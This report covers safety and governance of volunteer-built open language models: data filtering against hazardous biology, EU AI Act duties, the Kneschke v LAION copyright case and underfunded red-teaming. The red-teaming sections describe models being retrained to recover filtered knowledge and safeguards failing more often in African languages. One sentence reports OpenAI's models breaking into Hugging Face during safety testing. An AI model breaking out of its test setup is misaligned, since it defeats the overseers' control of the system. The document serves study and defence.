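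Finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how good the material would have to be. Filtering probably slows people most when they have little expertise and no collection of specialist text.

### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied with a question. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When given the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding unlearning made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text.

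In 2025 the researchers played down this weakness because a person with a search tool could read the source directly. O'Brien (2026), the other lead author, now thinks this reasoning relied too much on the chatbots of the time. People can gain a lot from AI agents even in work they already know how to do. O'Brien can code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from agents that run experiments around the clock.

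### Harms that need no special knowledge

Filtering seems to do little against harms such as abuse and harassment. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model that another team had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. It was only slightly harder to retrain to obey harmful requests, and easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suspect that a model needs particular documents to learn precise scientific facts, but can learn to be hostile or obedient from almost any text. A filter also wouldn't have prevented GPT-4chan, because Kilcher supplied the hateful posts after EleutherAI had released the original model.

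Much of the technical knowledge that hacking requires is also what programmers need to defend their systems. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the tasks the model practised on. The model scored 81% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, and it still beat its predecessor.

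That is a modest reduction for a very capable model. A volunteer project such as BigCode would face the same difficulty, because removing knowledge of security flaws from a coding model may also lead it to write insecure code.

### The harmless text that goes too

In one check, the list of terms flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share is probably lower on ordinary web pages, where hazardous biology is rarer. The paper's sample of terms includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", which helps explain why the list flagged so many harmless documents.

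Even with the classifier, the filter removed medical papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and the Wikipedia page of a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. It also removed a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer.

Losing a few hepatitis papers would hardly change a model's scores on general tests, but a nurse who asked it about hepatitis might notice. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to reduce unnecessary removals. A project that wants its model to be useful in clinics should test it on medical questions before accepting that tradeoff.

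### Does filtering work on larger models?

Companies have had conflicting results. Anthropic reported a similar success with filtering in 2025, while OpenAI found that its filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filter may matter, but the results are hard to compare because companies often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it.

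The best evidence on model size comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small reveal little about dangerous abilities. They either removed whole documents or hid only individual words or pieces of words, so that a model could still learn from the rest of the document.

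Both methods, hiding words and removing whole documents, worked better as the models grew. Hiding words made the largest model about as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computation. For removing whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Hiding words also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than removing documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

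The results on retraining are less encouraging for removing documents, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the medical documents needed only about 1.5 times as much medical text to catch up as one treated with unlearning. A model trained with hidden words needed 13 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for removing documents, but they used a different unlearning method for comparison and measured test scores instead of text prediction. Larger models also caught up after less retraining, relative to the size of their original training run.

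Projects can combine filtering with other methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text but also used some of it during training to push the model towards worse predictions on that subject. At one billion parameters, the model needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as a model trained with filtering alone. This is promising, though the study again tested only small models and medical knowledge.

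Filtering is already the usual safeguard for AI models that work with proteins and genomes. The makers of Evo 2, for instance, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), no one has yet tested how well such models resist retraining or how that resistance changes with model size.

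None of these experiments shows whether a very capable model could work out the missing knowledge. In a discussion of the original results, a reader objected to O'Brien that a model that understands chemistry and physics might derive what the filter removed, and that the only sure way to prevent this would be to damage its general reasoning. The objection is speculative for models of 6.9 billion parameters, but much more serious for current models, which solve research problems that have no published answer.

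O'Brien worries that *Deep Ignorance* "painted a too rosy picture" and that companies now treat filtering as a robust solution. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to help for a while but fail as models improve, and wants developers to invest in methods that also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt. Casper and colleagues also list protecting against dangerous text supplied to the model as an unsolved problem.

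### Could a volunteer project use the method?

Any group that can afford to train a model can afford the filter. Running it took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors, and the cloud company CoreWeave donated the machines that EleutherAI used to develop it. Training is the main expense, and the team's computing contract came to $476,000. A group that fine-tunes another developer's model gains little from the filter, because that model has already been trained on whatever data its developer chose.

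Groups that make datasets could have the most influence, since one filtered corpus can shape many models. That influence is also a danger. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a 2026 paper, points out that filtering public data can change other people's models without their knowledge. Word lists are well suited to removing particular facts or historical events, so it matters who writes them.

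For *Deep Ignorance*, the experts behind WMDP chose the papers, and Llama wrote and checked the list of terms. The researchers could use the existing test as their target, so they didn't try to decide where acceptable biology ends. A project that wants to prevent real harm would need specialists to set that limit. Virologists could judge which techniques are dangerous, and doctors and public health workers could identify what their patients would lose.

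Volunteers would be particularly useful for checking filters in languages other than English. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was trained only on English text, and translation exercises may have caused some of its false alarms. A model like BLOOM would need checks in all 46 of its languages, or it might learn from a French paper what the filter had removed in English. BigScience had native speakers set the cutoffs for its quality filters, and a similar group could examine samples of what a safety filter removes.

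Open review of a filter is harder when its list of terms could help someone do harm. EleutherAI could be fairly open about its filter because the proxy knowledge is not dangerous in itself. The team published its code and a sample of 100 terms, but blacked out the criteria in its instructions to Llama and withheld the removed documents.

Withholding the removed documents offers limited protection if the original corpus is public, since people can compare it with the filtered version. LAION faced the same problem when it cleaned LAION-5B. The crude filter in *Deep Ignorance* makes dangerous documents somewhat harder to find this way because so many of the 35 million documents it removed are harmless. A more accurate filter would keep more medical papers, but it would also make the dangerous documents easier to find among those removed.

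A volunteer project could publish the broad topics it filtered, the number of documents it removed, the filter's error rates and harmless examples of its mistakes. It could also give people a way to challenge those mistakes. A small group that includes outside specialists could keep the full list and the removed text. The project would have to choose this group before training starts, because an error in the filter may not show until the end of the run, and correcting it could mean training the model again.

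## What does the law ask of a project without a company behind it?

The law requires fairly little of most volunteer projects, but a person or organisation must carry out those duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a project that gives away a large general-purpose model must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Copyright law also governs how a project collects that data. Two courts in Hamburg have ruled that LAION could lawfully copy a photograph while building its dataset, but the photographer has appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

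### Who answers for a model that hundreds of people built?

BigScience, which had no legal entity, licensed BLOOM in the name of its participants and tried to protect them from lawsuits. Under the license, each contributor supplies their work "as is" and accepts no liability to users for damages unless the law requires it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Users are accountable for what they generate with the model. A company that offers customers a warranty must cover any resulting claims against contributors.

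These terms don't bind a novelist whose book is in the training data, or a person the model falsely describes as a criminal. If they have a legal claim, they need to find someone to sue.

| Possible defendant | In BigScience's case | What could make them responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributors | Over a thousand registered participants | Their own acts, such as copying text unlawfully |
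| Host organisation | Hugging Face | Coordinating the project, or the acts of its staff |
| Supplier of computing | French public bodies | Probably little, unless they also directed the work |
| Publisher of the weights | BigScience, through Hugging Face's website | Releasing the model under its name |

LAION is a registered association, so the photographer could sue it by name, but registration also usually protects members' own savings from such a claim. In an informal group, a claimant may sue whichever participant is easiest to find or has the most money. BigScience was informal, so its participants were probably more exposed to personal claims.

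### Who is the provider under the AI Act?

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A person or body based outside Europe still counts as a provider, as does one that gives the model away for free.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to collaborations. If a consortium publishes a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. A website that only stores the model is not the provider. The definition does not mention supplying computers, so a sponsor that only lends a cluster should not count either.

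The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them. For BLOOM, they suggest that Hugging Face is responsible under the Act, because its employees managed the programme and stepped in when consensus was too slow. Hugging Face could reply that 30 working groups made the decisions, and nobody appears to have settled the matter.

It is also unclear whether a volunteer release counts as putting a model on the market. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving them away. The Commission gives no example of a purely volunteer project and calls for a case-by-case assessment. A nonprofit would be unwise to assume it is exempt, especially if a company sponsors it and plans to build products on the model.

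As a rough test, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations (single arithmetic steps) to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that passes this test but can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose.

The Commission originally proposed a lower threshold. It raised the figure to 10²³ operations because the models just below that level in its examples came from academic groups and research nonprofits, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover. The higher threshold excludes many volunteer projects, but not the largest. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

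People who fine-tune a model rarely become providers themselves. The Commission would normally treat them as providers only if their fine-tuning took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

### What the open-source exemption removes

Providers of open-source models escape three of the Act's duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk:

| Duty | Open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
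|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

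The two remaining duties both concern training data, which open weights do not reveal. The copyright policy must include a way to find and respect legal opt-outs from data mining. The Commission has published a template for the training data summary, according to *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The summary should be easy for a project that documents its sources as carefully as BigScience did, but will be harder for one that downloaded a web crawl and kept no records.

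To qualify for the exemption, a project must publish the model's weights, its design and instructions for using it. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires very large companies to ask permission.

It is less clear whether a RAIL qualifies. The European Commission writes that a licence may restrict use only to ensure credit and sharing on the same terms, but a few paragraphs later it also accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. BLOOM's bans on discrimination and on exploiting children fit that description well. Its ban on unlabelled machine-generated text in any context is harder to defend, since most such text is harmless. A project that wants both a RAIL and the exemption should keep its list of forbidden uses short and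 tie each one to a serious harm.

### How charging money affects the exemption

A provider can lose the exemption by charging for the model, even indirectly. The Commission considers a provider to be charging if academics use the model for free but companies pay. Esethu, the isiXhosa speech licence, works roughly this way, so a general-purpose model on the same terms would not qualify for the exemption. A provider also loses the exemption if people can get the model only through its own website and that site charges for access or shows paid adverts.

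Selling optional support, training or a premium version doesn't count as charging, as long as the free model works without them. Dealings between very small businesses don't count either.

The Commission also treats personal data like a price if users have to provide it to get a model, unless the provider uses it only for security. A project with gated access can therefore probably keep email addresses to warn people about a dangerous flaw, but shouldn't use them to send a sponsor's newsletter.

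A project that loses the exemption can still release its model, but it must prepare the two sets of documents and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative. This is tedious for volunteers but manageable if a host organisation has staff to do it.

### When systemic-risk duties apply

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 26 times as many as BLOOM's. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose abilities or impact are comparable. The exemptions for open-source providers don't apply to models that pose systemic risk.

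A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. It may argue for an exemption on the grounds that the model is less capable than the figure suggests, but the Commission won't accept planned safeguards as a reason. The provider must then keep assessing and reducing the risks throughout the model's life, which BigScience could not have done without a permanent host.

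### Changes and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The regulation delays many rules for high-risk AI systems and bans some further practices (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). It also gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the main changes concern deadlines and supervision. The duties in the table above appear to be unchanged.

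These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models, such as BLOOM, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and they don't have to retrain a model if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, order a recall and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a volunteer association is €15 million. The Commission promises to be proportionate, and it seems very unlikely to impose a fine near that size for a missing summary. A recall would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

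### Two invented projects

Suppose thirty volunteers train a model that turns spoken Ewe into text. It can't do anything else, so it isn't a general-purpose model, however much computing power they use. These rules don't require the volunteers to provide a copyright policy or summary, even if they sell the model. They still need a lawful basis for using each recording, and European privacy law may apply because a voice can identify a speaker.

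A second group of 400 volunteers, coordinated by an association in Lyon, trains a text model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. A cloud company lends its cluster. The training takes:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

This is more than eight times the threshold for a general-purpose model but less than a tenth of the one for systemic risk. If the association releases the model under Apache 2.0, it is probably the provider and owes only the copyright policy and the summary. Its position depends on a few choices:

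| If | Then |
|---|---|
| The cloud company sells optional support | The exemption stays |
| Commercial users must pay for a licence | The association loses the exemption |
| The cloud company ordered the model and releases it under its own name | The company is the provider |
| The volunteers train on 24 trillion tokens instead | The model crosses 10²⁵ operations, and the systemic-risk duties apply |

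The association should put the answers in a written agreement with the company before training begins. Otherwise each may assume the other is preparing the documents.

### The photograph in Kneschke v LAION

The German stock photographer Robert Kneschke licensed a picture to an agency, which put a watermarked preview on its website, as the law firm CMS notes in *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*. By January 2021, the agency's terms forbade visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

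LAION's software downloaded the preview in the second half of 2021. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of a court press release, describes the steps. LAION took the picture's address and caption from an existing American dataset, downloaded the picture, and used software to check whether the caption matched the picture. It did, so LAION added the address and caption to LAION-5B.

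Kneschke found many of his photographs through the dataset in April 2023 and asked LAION to remove them. LAION replied that it "only maintains a database containing links", as PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024) reports. That was true of the published dataset, but LAION had to copy the pictures to make it, and Kneschke sued over that copying.

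German law, following an EU directive, has two exceptions that could permit it. Both cover text and data mining, which means using software to analyse works for information such as patterns and trends:

- **The general exception** is open to anyone, including companies, who has lawful access to a work. The owner can opt out, but for works online the opt-out must be machine-readable.
- **The research exception** is for universities and other non-commercial research bodies. Owners can't opt out of it.

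The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the case on 27 September 2024 under the research exception. It accepted that building a dataset can be scientific research, and gave weight to LAION offering the dataset to researchers for free. It did not decide whether the general exception applied, but suggested that the agency's plain English ban might count as machine-readable because software can now interpret ordinary language.

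### The appeal ruling of 10 December 2025

The Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION, this time under both exceptions. Its press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), explains that the agency's ban counted as Kneschke's own, since he had used the agency to sell his pictures. But the court found that the ban was not machine-readable when LAION made the copy, because Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could have read the terms, recognized that they ruled out data mining, and skipped the picture automatically.

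On research, the court found that LAION had worked methodically towards future knowledge and that others could check its work. Companies could use the dataset too, but no private company had a decisive influence over LAION. This last point matters for volunteer projects with a dominant sponsor. If the cloud company in Lyon chose the data and got the results before anyone else, the association might be unable to use the research exception.

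The ruling covers only one download, which LAION made to compare a picture with its caption. The court left open whether training an image generator also counts as data mining. The ruling also doesn't protect everyone who uses LAION-5B to download the pictures, since a company can't rely on LAION's status as a research body.

The part about opt-outs may also become outdated quickly. In Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), Paul Keller doubts that a court would reach the same result for a download made in 2025, when language models could easily read a website's terms. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about what form an opt-out must take. In 2024 an Amsterdam court required one that automated systems can detect and process in practice, but in 2025 a Danish court accepted a ban in a website's published data policy.

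There is no agreed way to write an opt-out. Many websites use robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, but it was not designed to distinguish AI training from ordinary search. Keller describes several competing extensions and a standards group whose work on common terms had largely stalled. In late 2025, the Commission was consulting on a list of accepted formats. A project that collects web pages today would be safest if it obeyed all the common signals and used software to check each site's written terms, though it would lose some pages it could lawfully have used.

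### The appeal to the Federal Court of Justice

The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction, which left the question of whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called this a textbook example of data mining because it produced information about whether the picture and caption matched.

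Kneschke's argument seems weak on this point. The German statute defines data mining as the automated analysis of "one or more" works, and LAION in any case repeated the comparison billions of times. His better argument is probably that the agency had clearly refused permission.

The court had not ruled by 5 December 2026. Its decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). The decision may not end the case, since Koch explained that the court must refer open questions about the EU directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, expected a referral.

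The EU court has a case about AI training, brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google. On 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, wrote that the general exception usually covers training on protected works, but only if developers have lawful access, which rules out obvious pirate sites (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to. Szpunar also considered the questions about training inadmissible, so the judges might not answer them.

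### Lawful use over an author's objection

Kneschke never agreed to LAION's use of his picture, and the agency's terms forbade it. Both Hamburg courts still found the use lawful. Even a perfect machine-readable opt-out would not have changed the result under the research exception. Under the general exception, an opt-out has to be in place when someone makes the copy, so an author who discovers the copying afterward can no longer opt out of it.

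An author may also have no control over the opt-out. Kneschke could not edit the agency's website, and if the agency had welcomed AI developers, his objection might have had no legal effect. Photographers who sell through several agencies depend on all of them to word the opt-out correctly.

There are good reasons to let researchers use work without permission. They could hardly study propaganda or biased news reporting if every publisher could refuse, and asking every owner is impractical. But these reasons apply much less when someone has asked the project to leave their pictures out. LAION could have deleted Kneschke's links from its 5.85 billion without noticeably weakening the dataset.

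For most large datasets, a project can honour any sincere removal request without losing much, whether or not the law requires it, as BigCode chose to do with its voluntary opt-out. Removal is harder for a small-language corpus, where one newspaper might supply a third of the text. In that case, the project could reasonably ask the newspaper to reconsider, or offer it something in return, before removing the articles.

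## Which safety work is left undone, and who could do it?

Volunteer-built projects have tried many kinds of safety work, but they struggle to keep it going after a release. They rarely test their models for dangerous abilities. Red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harm, has barely begun in most of the world's languages. Companies, foundations and governments could pay for more of this work, though each would gain some influence over the projects it funded.

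### Interviews in which safety hardly came up

In a study first published in September 2025, Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects. They sorted the projects into five kinds: those run by a single company, such as Meta's Llama; those run by a single research institute, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo; those run by a consortium, such as OpenGPT-X, which ten German organisations built; grassroots projects with a nonprofit sponsor, such as EleutherAI's Pythia and the Polish model Bielik; and grassroots projects with a company sponsor, such as BigScience.

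The grassroots projects combined open participation with substantial central control. EleutherAI lets volunteers start their own projects, but its core team makes the final decisions about its two main software libraries because so many people depend on them. At BigScience, Hugging Face's chief scientific officer held final authority, so one person could presumably have stopped BLOOM's release, although the project described its decisions as consensual.

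Linåker and colleagues call it striking that safety, apart from copyright and data licensing, was "largely absent" from the findings. The interviews could have missed safety work, since they lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered how people collaborate, why they take part and who governs. A developer who had worked on safety for years might have had no reason to mention it, so the absence doesn't show that open developers neglect safety. BigScience, for example, had written a licence against harmful uses, and EleutherAI had published *Deep Ignorance*, its data filtering experiment, a month before the study appeared.

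The study is better evidence that volunteers don't regularly do red-teaming or test for dangerous abilities in these projects. It lists more than 40 ways for outsiders to contribute, from writing test questions in their own language to reporting software bugs, and none of them is work of this kind. If volunteers regularly did it, someone would probably have mentioned it. SpeakLeash, the foundation behind Bielik, ran the closest example, a survey on toxic text that drew over 60,000 responses.

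Companies, like volunteers, report little about their safety work. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for popular open models from ten organisations, nearly all of them companies. Six mentioned safety in connection with their training data. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. The others may have run such tests without reporting them.

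### Five tasks that need staff or money

| Task | What a community project has done | Cost, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | EleutherAI tested its filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology | Over $200,000 for the questions and papers, which others produced |
| Red-teaming in many languages | Masakhane assessed which African languages are ready for safety tests | A grant through the industry group MLCommons |
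| Incident reports | LAION takes reports about its datasets | – |
| Dataset maintenance | LAION corrected LAION-5B; BigCode removed code on request | – |
| Legal defence | LAION defended its data collection in three German courts | – |

The missing figures are a problem in themselves, because a project can't easily ask a funder for money without knowing how much it needs.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

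Prices for general tests give a rough idea of the cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine sets of tasks. The models worked as agents, carrying out each task over many steps. Repeating every test eight times would raise the bill to about $320,000. A group with only one agent to test would pay far less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost per agent at roughly $800 for eight of the leaderboard's task sets.

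Repeating tests matters because someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying. A model that completes a harmful task one time in ten will usually fail a single test, but over eight independent attempts it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. A project that tests each task only once could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

Researchers can cut the computing needed for ordinary question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, they can cut it by a factor of about 3.5 at most. Rankings are also less useful for safety, because a project needs to know whether its model can do a particular dangerous thing, and a model that ranks as safer than its rivals may still be able to do it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of testing is rising even though running a model is getting cheaper.

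Openness can make a volunteer project's models more expensive to test. EleutherAI published 2,464 snapshots of its Pythia models, and testing all of them could cost more than the original training.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities also requires secure computers to run it on and specialists to judge its answers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026. A volunteer group running capable agents on borrowed machines would probably have more trouble containing the agents than OpenAI did.

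### Red-teaming in African languages

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) did the groundwork for Masakhane in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, which rates how ready African languages are for safety tests. They compared languages by the amount of text online, the quality of machine translation, the number of speakers, and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. They rated 15 languages "fully ready", including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Another ten, including isiXhosa, were "mostly ready", and 33, including Dholuo, were "emerging". The rest of Africa's 2,000-plus languages need more basic support first.

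This is a sensible guide to where researchers can build a test soon, but a poor one to where people most need it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) cites research finding that harmful requests get past a model's safeguards more easily in languages with fewer resources. The languages with the weakest safeguards may therefore be the last to get tests. We also can't learn much from a national AI policy about whether a chatbot will give dangerous answers in a particular language.

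The available results are worrying. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, suggests that the safeguards of a model rated 90% safe in English may fail 35–55% of the time in these languages. On UbuntuGuard, a test based on African policies, one model's F1 score fell from 36.9 in English to 1.4 in African languages. General models also did better on UbuntuGuard than models built for safety, so a project can't assume that a ready-made safety filter will work.

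Local volunteers would be especially valuable here. When people in Nigeria and Ghana red-teamed image generators, they found harms that Western safety frameworks had not anticipated. Paying them need not be very expensive. Suppose BigScience had hired two speakers of each of BLOOM's 46 languages for 20 hours, at the $16.50 an hour on which BigCode based its pay:

46 × 2 × 20 × $16.50 = $30,360

That is less than BigCode spent on marking private information in code. It leaves out the staff who would design the tests, check the results and support people who had to read disturbing text. It would also pay for only one round, and each new version of the model would need another.

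### Complaints, upkeep and lawsuits

Someone has to stay with a project to answer complaints and maintain its data. A developer at Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that many open AI projects disappear after a month or two. Another, at the National Library of Norway, said that "nobody wants to do the data work". Masakhane decided to hire a community manager because its volunteers kept moving on to other jobs.

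BigCode went 41 months between updates, and LAION's engineer took seven months to answer a report. Both delays fit this pattern. Neither task required a supercomputer, and a part-time maintainer with a secure salary might have prevented both delays.

Incidents involving a model are harder to track than faults in a dataset, because the project has to wait for someone to report them. Testers may also fear legal trouble. Casper and colleagues note that some major developers of open models don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test those models in good faith. A volunteer project could make that promise at almost no expense.

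Some projects have much more legal help than others. The National Library of Norway routinely consults lawyers about its training data, while Masakhane can't afford extensive advice and relies on academic and community conventions. LAION's long case against a photographer shows that a small association can defend itself in court, but one lawsuit could easily end a group with no legal identity or savings.

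### The argument for public money

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that safety requires "sustained investment that volunteer communities and underfunded organizations cannot reliably provide". They mean investment in red-teaming, training models to behave well, and monitoring for new harms after release. They add that developers determine much of a model's safety when they choose its data, so funding that arrives after release is too late for some of the work.

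Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for computing, data, post-training and the running of open models, which universities, national laboratories and other publicly accountable bodies would maintain. Safety is one of their reasons. Another is that only a few organisations can afford to train and run large models, and the companies among them can stop sharing their models at any time.

Tan and colleagues' most useful proposal for safety is to attach conditions to public funding. A project that took the money would have to allow audits and keep each version of its model available for testing. The organisation supplying the computers would be separate from the developers being audited. Tan and colleagues expect critics to object that public technology projects are slow and vulnerable to capture by special interests. In response, they cite successes such as GPS and the physics laboratory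 CERN, and suggest that governments could redirect money they already spend on AI.

The paper does not measure how often volunteers abandon safety work, and some of its contributors belong to groups, including LAION, that could benefit from public funding. Still, the delays at BigCode and LAION support the claim that volunteers can't do this work reliably.

Public money for computing doesn't automatically pay for safety work. France paid for BigScience's computing, but the project never fully built the organisation meant to govern its data. A government that wants safety work should budget for it separately and keep paying after training ends.

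### Can outsiders, shared tools or small models fill the gap?

One reply to Tan and colleagues is that outsiders can do much of the safety work for free. Volunteer projects often give them more to examine than companies do. But outsiders choose what to study and have little reason to choose an obscure model. About 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads. Even for LAION-5B, which was widely used, outside scrutiny came late.

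Shared tools make testing cheaper. Thousands of people and organisations use EleutherAI's evaluation library in their own products, according to one of its developers. EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards* describes a research coalition, hosted by EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh, that runs a public collection of test results. The collection could save a lot of money, because companies, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately to run the same tests. A project still needs someone to run the software and interpret the results.

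There is a strong case for exempting small models from safety work on some risks. Volunteers who build speech recognition for the Ewe language, for example, don't need to test whether it can help someone make a weapon. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the ten most downloaded open models differ too much in ability and risk for a single standard.

A small team can work with a powerful model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open models only several months behind the best closed ones, and volunteers can fine-tune any of them. Small models can also cause other serious harms. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. Safety tests should depend on what a model can do and who will use it, rather than on team size, which is a poor guide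 to either.

### Who could take on the work?

| Who | Best suited to | Cost to the project's independence |
|---|---|---|
| Host company | Complaints, screening uploads, fast removals | The company sets priorities and can reassign its staff |
| Foundation | Legal defence, salaries for maintainers | The project has to fit the funder's aims and accept its terms |
| Public institute | Language tests, long-term data storage | Formal agreements and national priorities limit what volunteers can do |
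| Government evaluator | Tests for dangerous abilities | The state sees the model early and may keep results secret |
| Shared service | Common tests, a register of incidents | Members have less say over the tests and share their blind spots |

Host companies can start soonest because they already have the staff and the download pages. They also have the clearest conflict of interest, since a bad test result could embarrass the company that sponsored the model. Foundations have less of a stake in the model, but they attach conditions to their funding, as African researchers found when funders required them to give up all rights to their data.

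Public institutes can help build safety tests. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, helped develop SEA-HELM, which tests models for safety, among other things, in languages such as Thai, Tamil and Vietnamese. An African equivalent could build on Masakhane's groundwork. But AI Singapore requires contracts for most outside contributions, which would put off many volunteers who have only a free evening.

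Government evaluators are the best choice for the most dangerous tests, because they can employ cleared specialists and protect the results. The UK AI Security Institute has already worked with EleutherAI and maintains Inspect, free software for testing models. But evaluators are short of time, and some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a company's model before its release. A volunteer project with a modest model would probably be a low priority, but it usually has no product launch to meet, so it could wait.

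A shared service with several funders looks like the best option for routine tests and incident reports. No single funder could control it, and projects could keep the final decision on release. They should agree in advance that the service may publish bad results, or a sponsor could suppress them. Dataset maintenance should stay with people who know the data, ideally paid by a foundation.

### Could a volunteer project stop a release as OpenAI did?

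In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. To withhold the model, the company needed paid staff to test it, managers with the authority to block its release, and control of the weights.

Like OpenAI, a volunteer project usually controls its weights until it uploads them. The exception is a run like Covenant-72B, in which every participant already has a copy. After publication, OpenAI has no more control than a volunteer project does. To give people the authority to refuse a release, the project only has to name them and the results that would make them refuse. It is most likely to lack testers, but an outside service could supply them.

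OpenAI's refusal is good evidence that its internal checks can stop a release. Outsiders can't tell from it whether the company has released other models that should have failed, or whether its standards are strict enough. A volunteer project could make its own checks easier to judge by publishing its limits before training begins and its test results before anyone uploads the weights.
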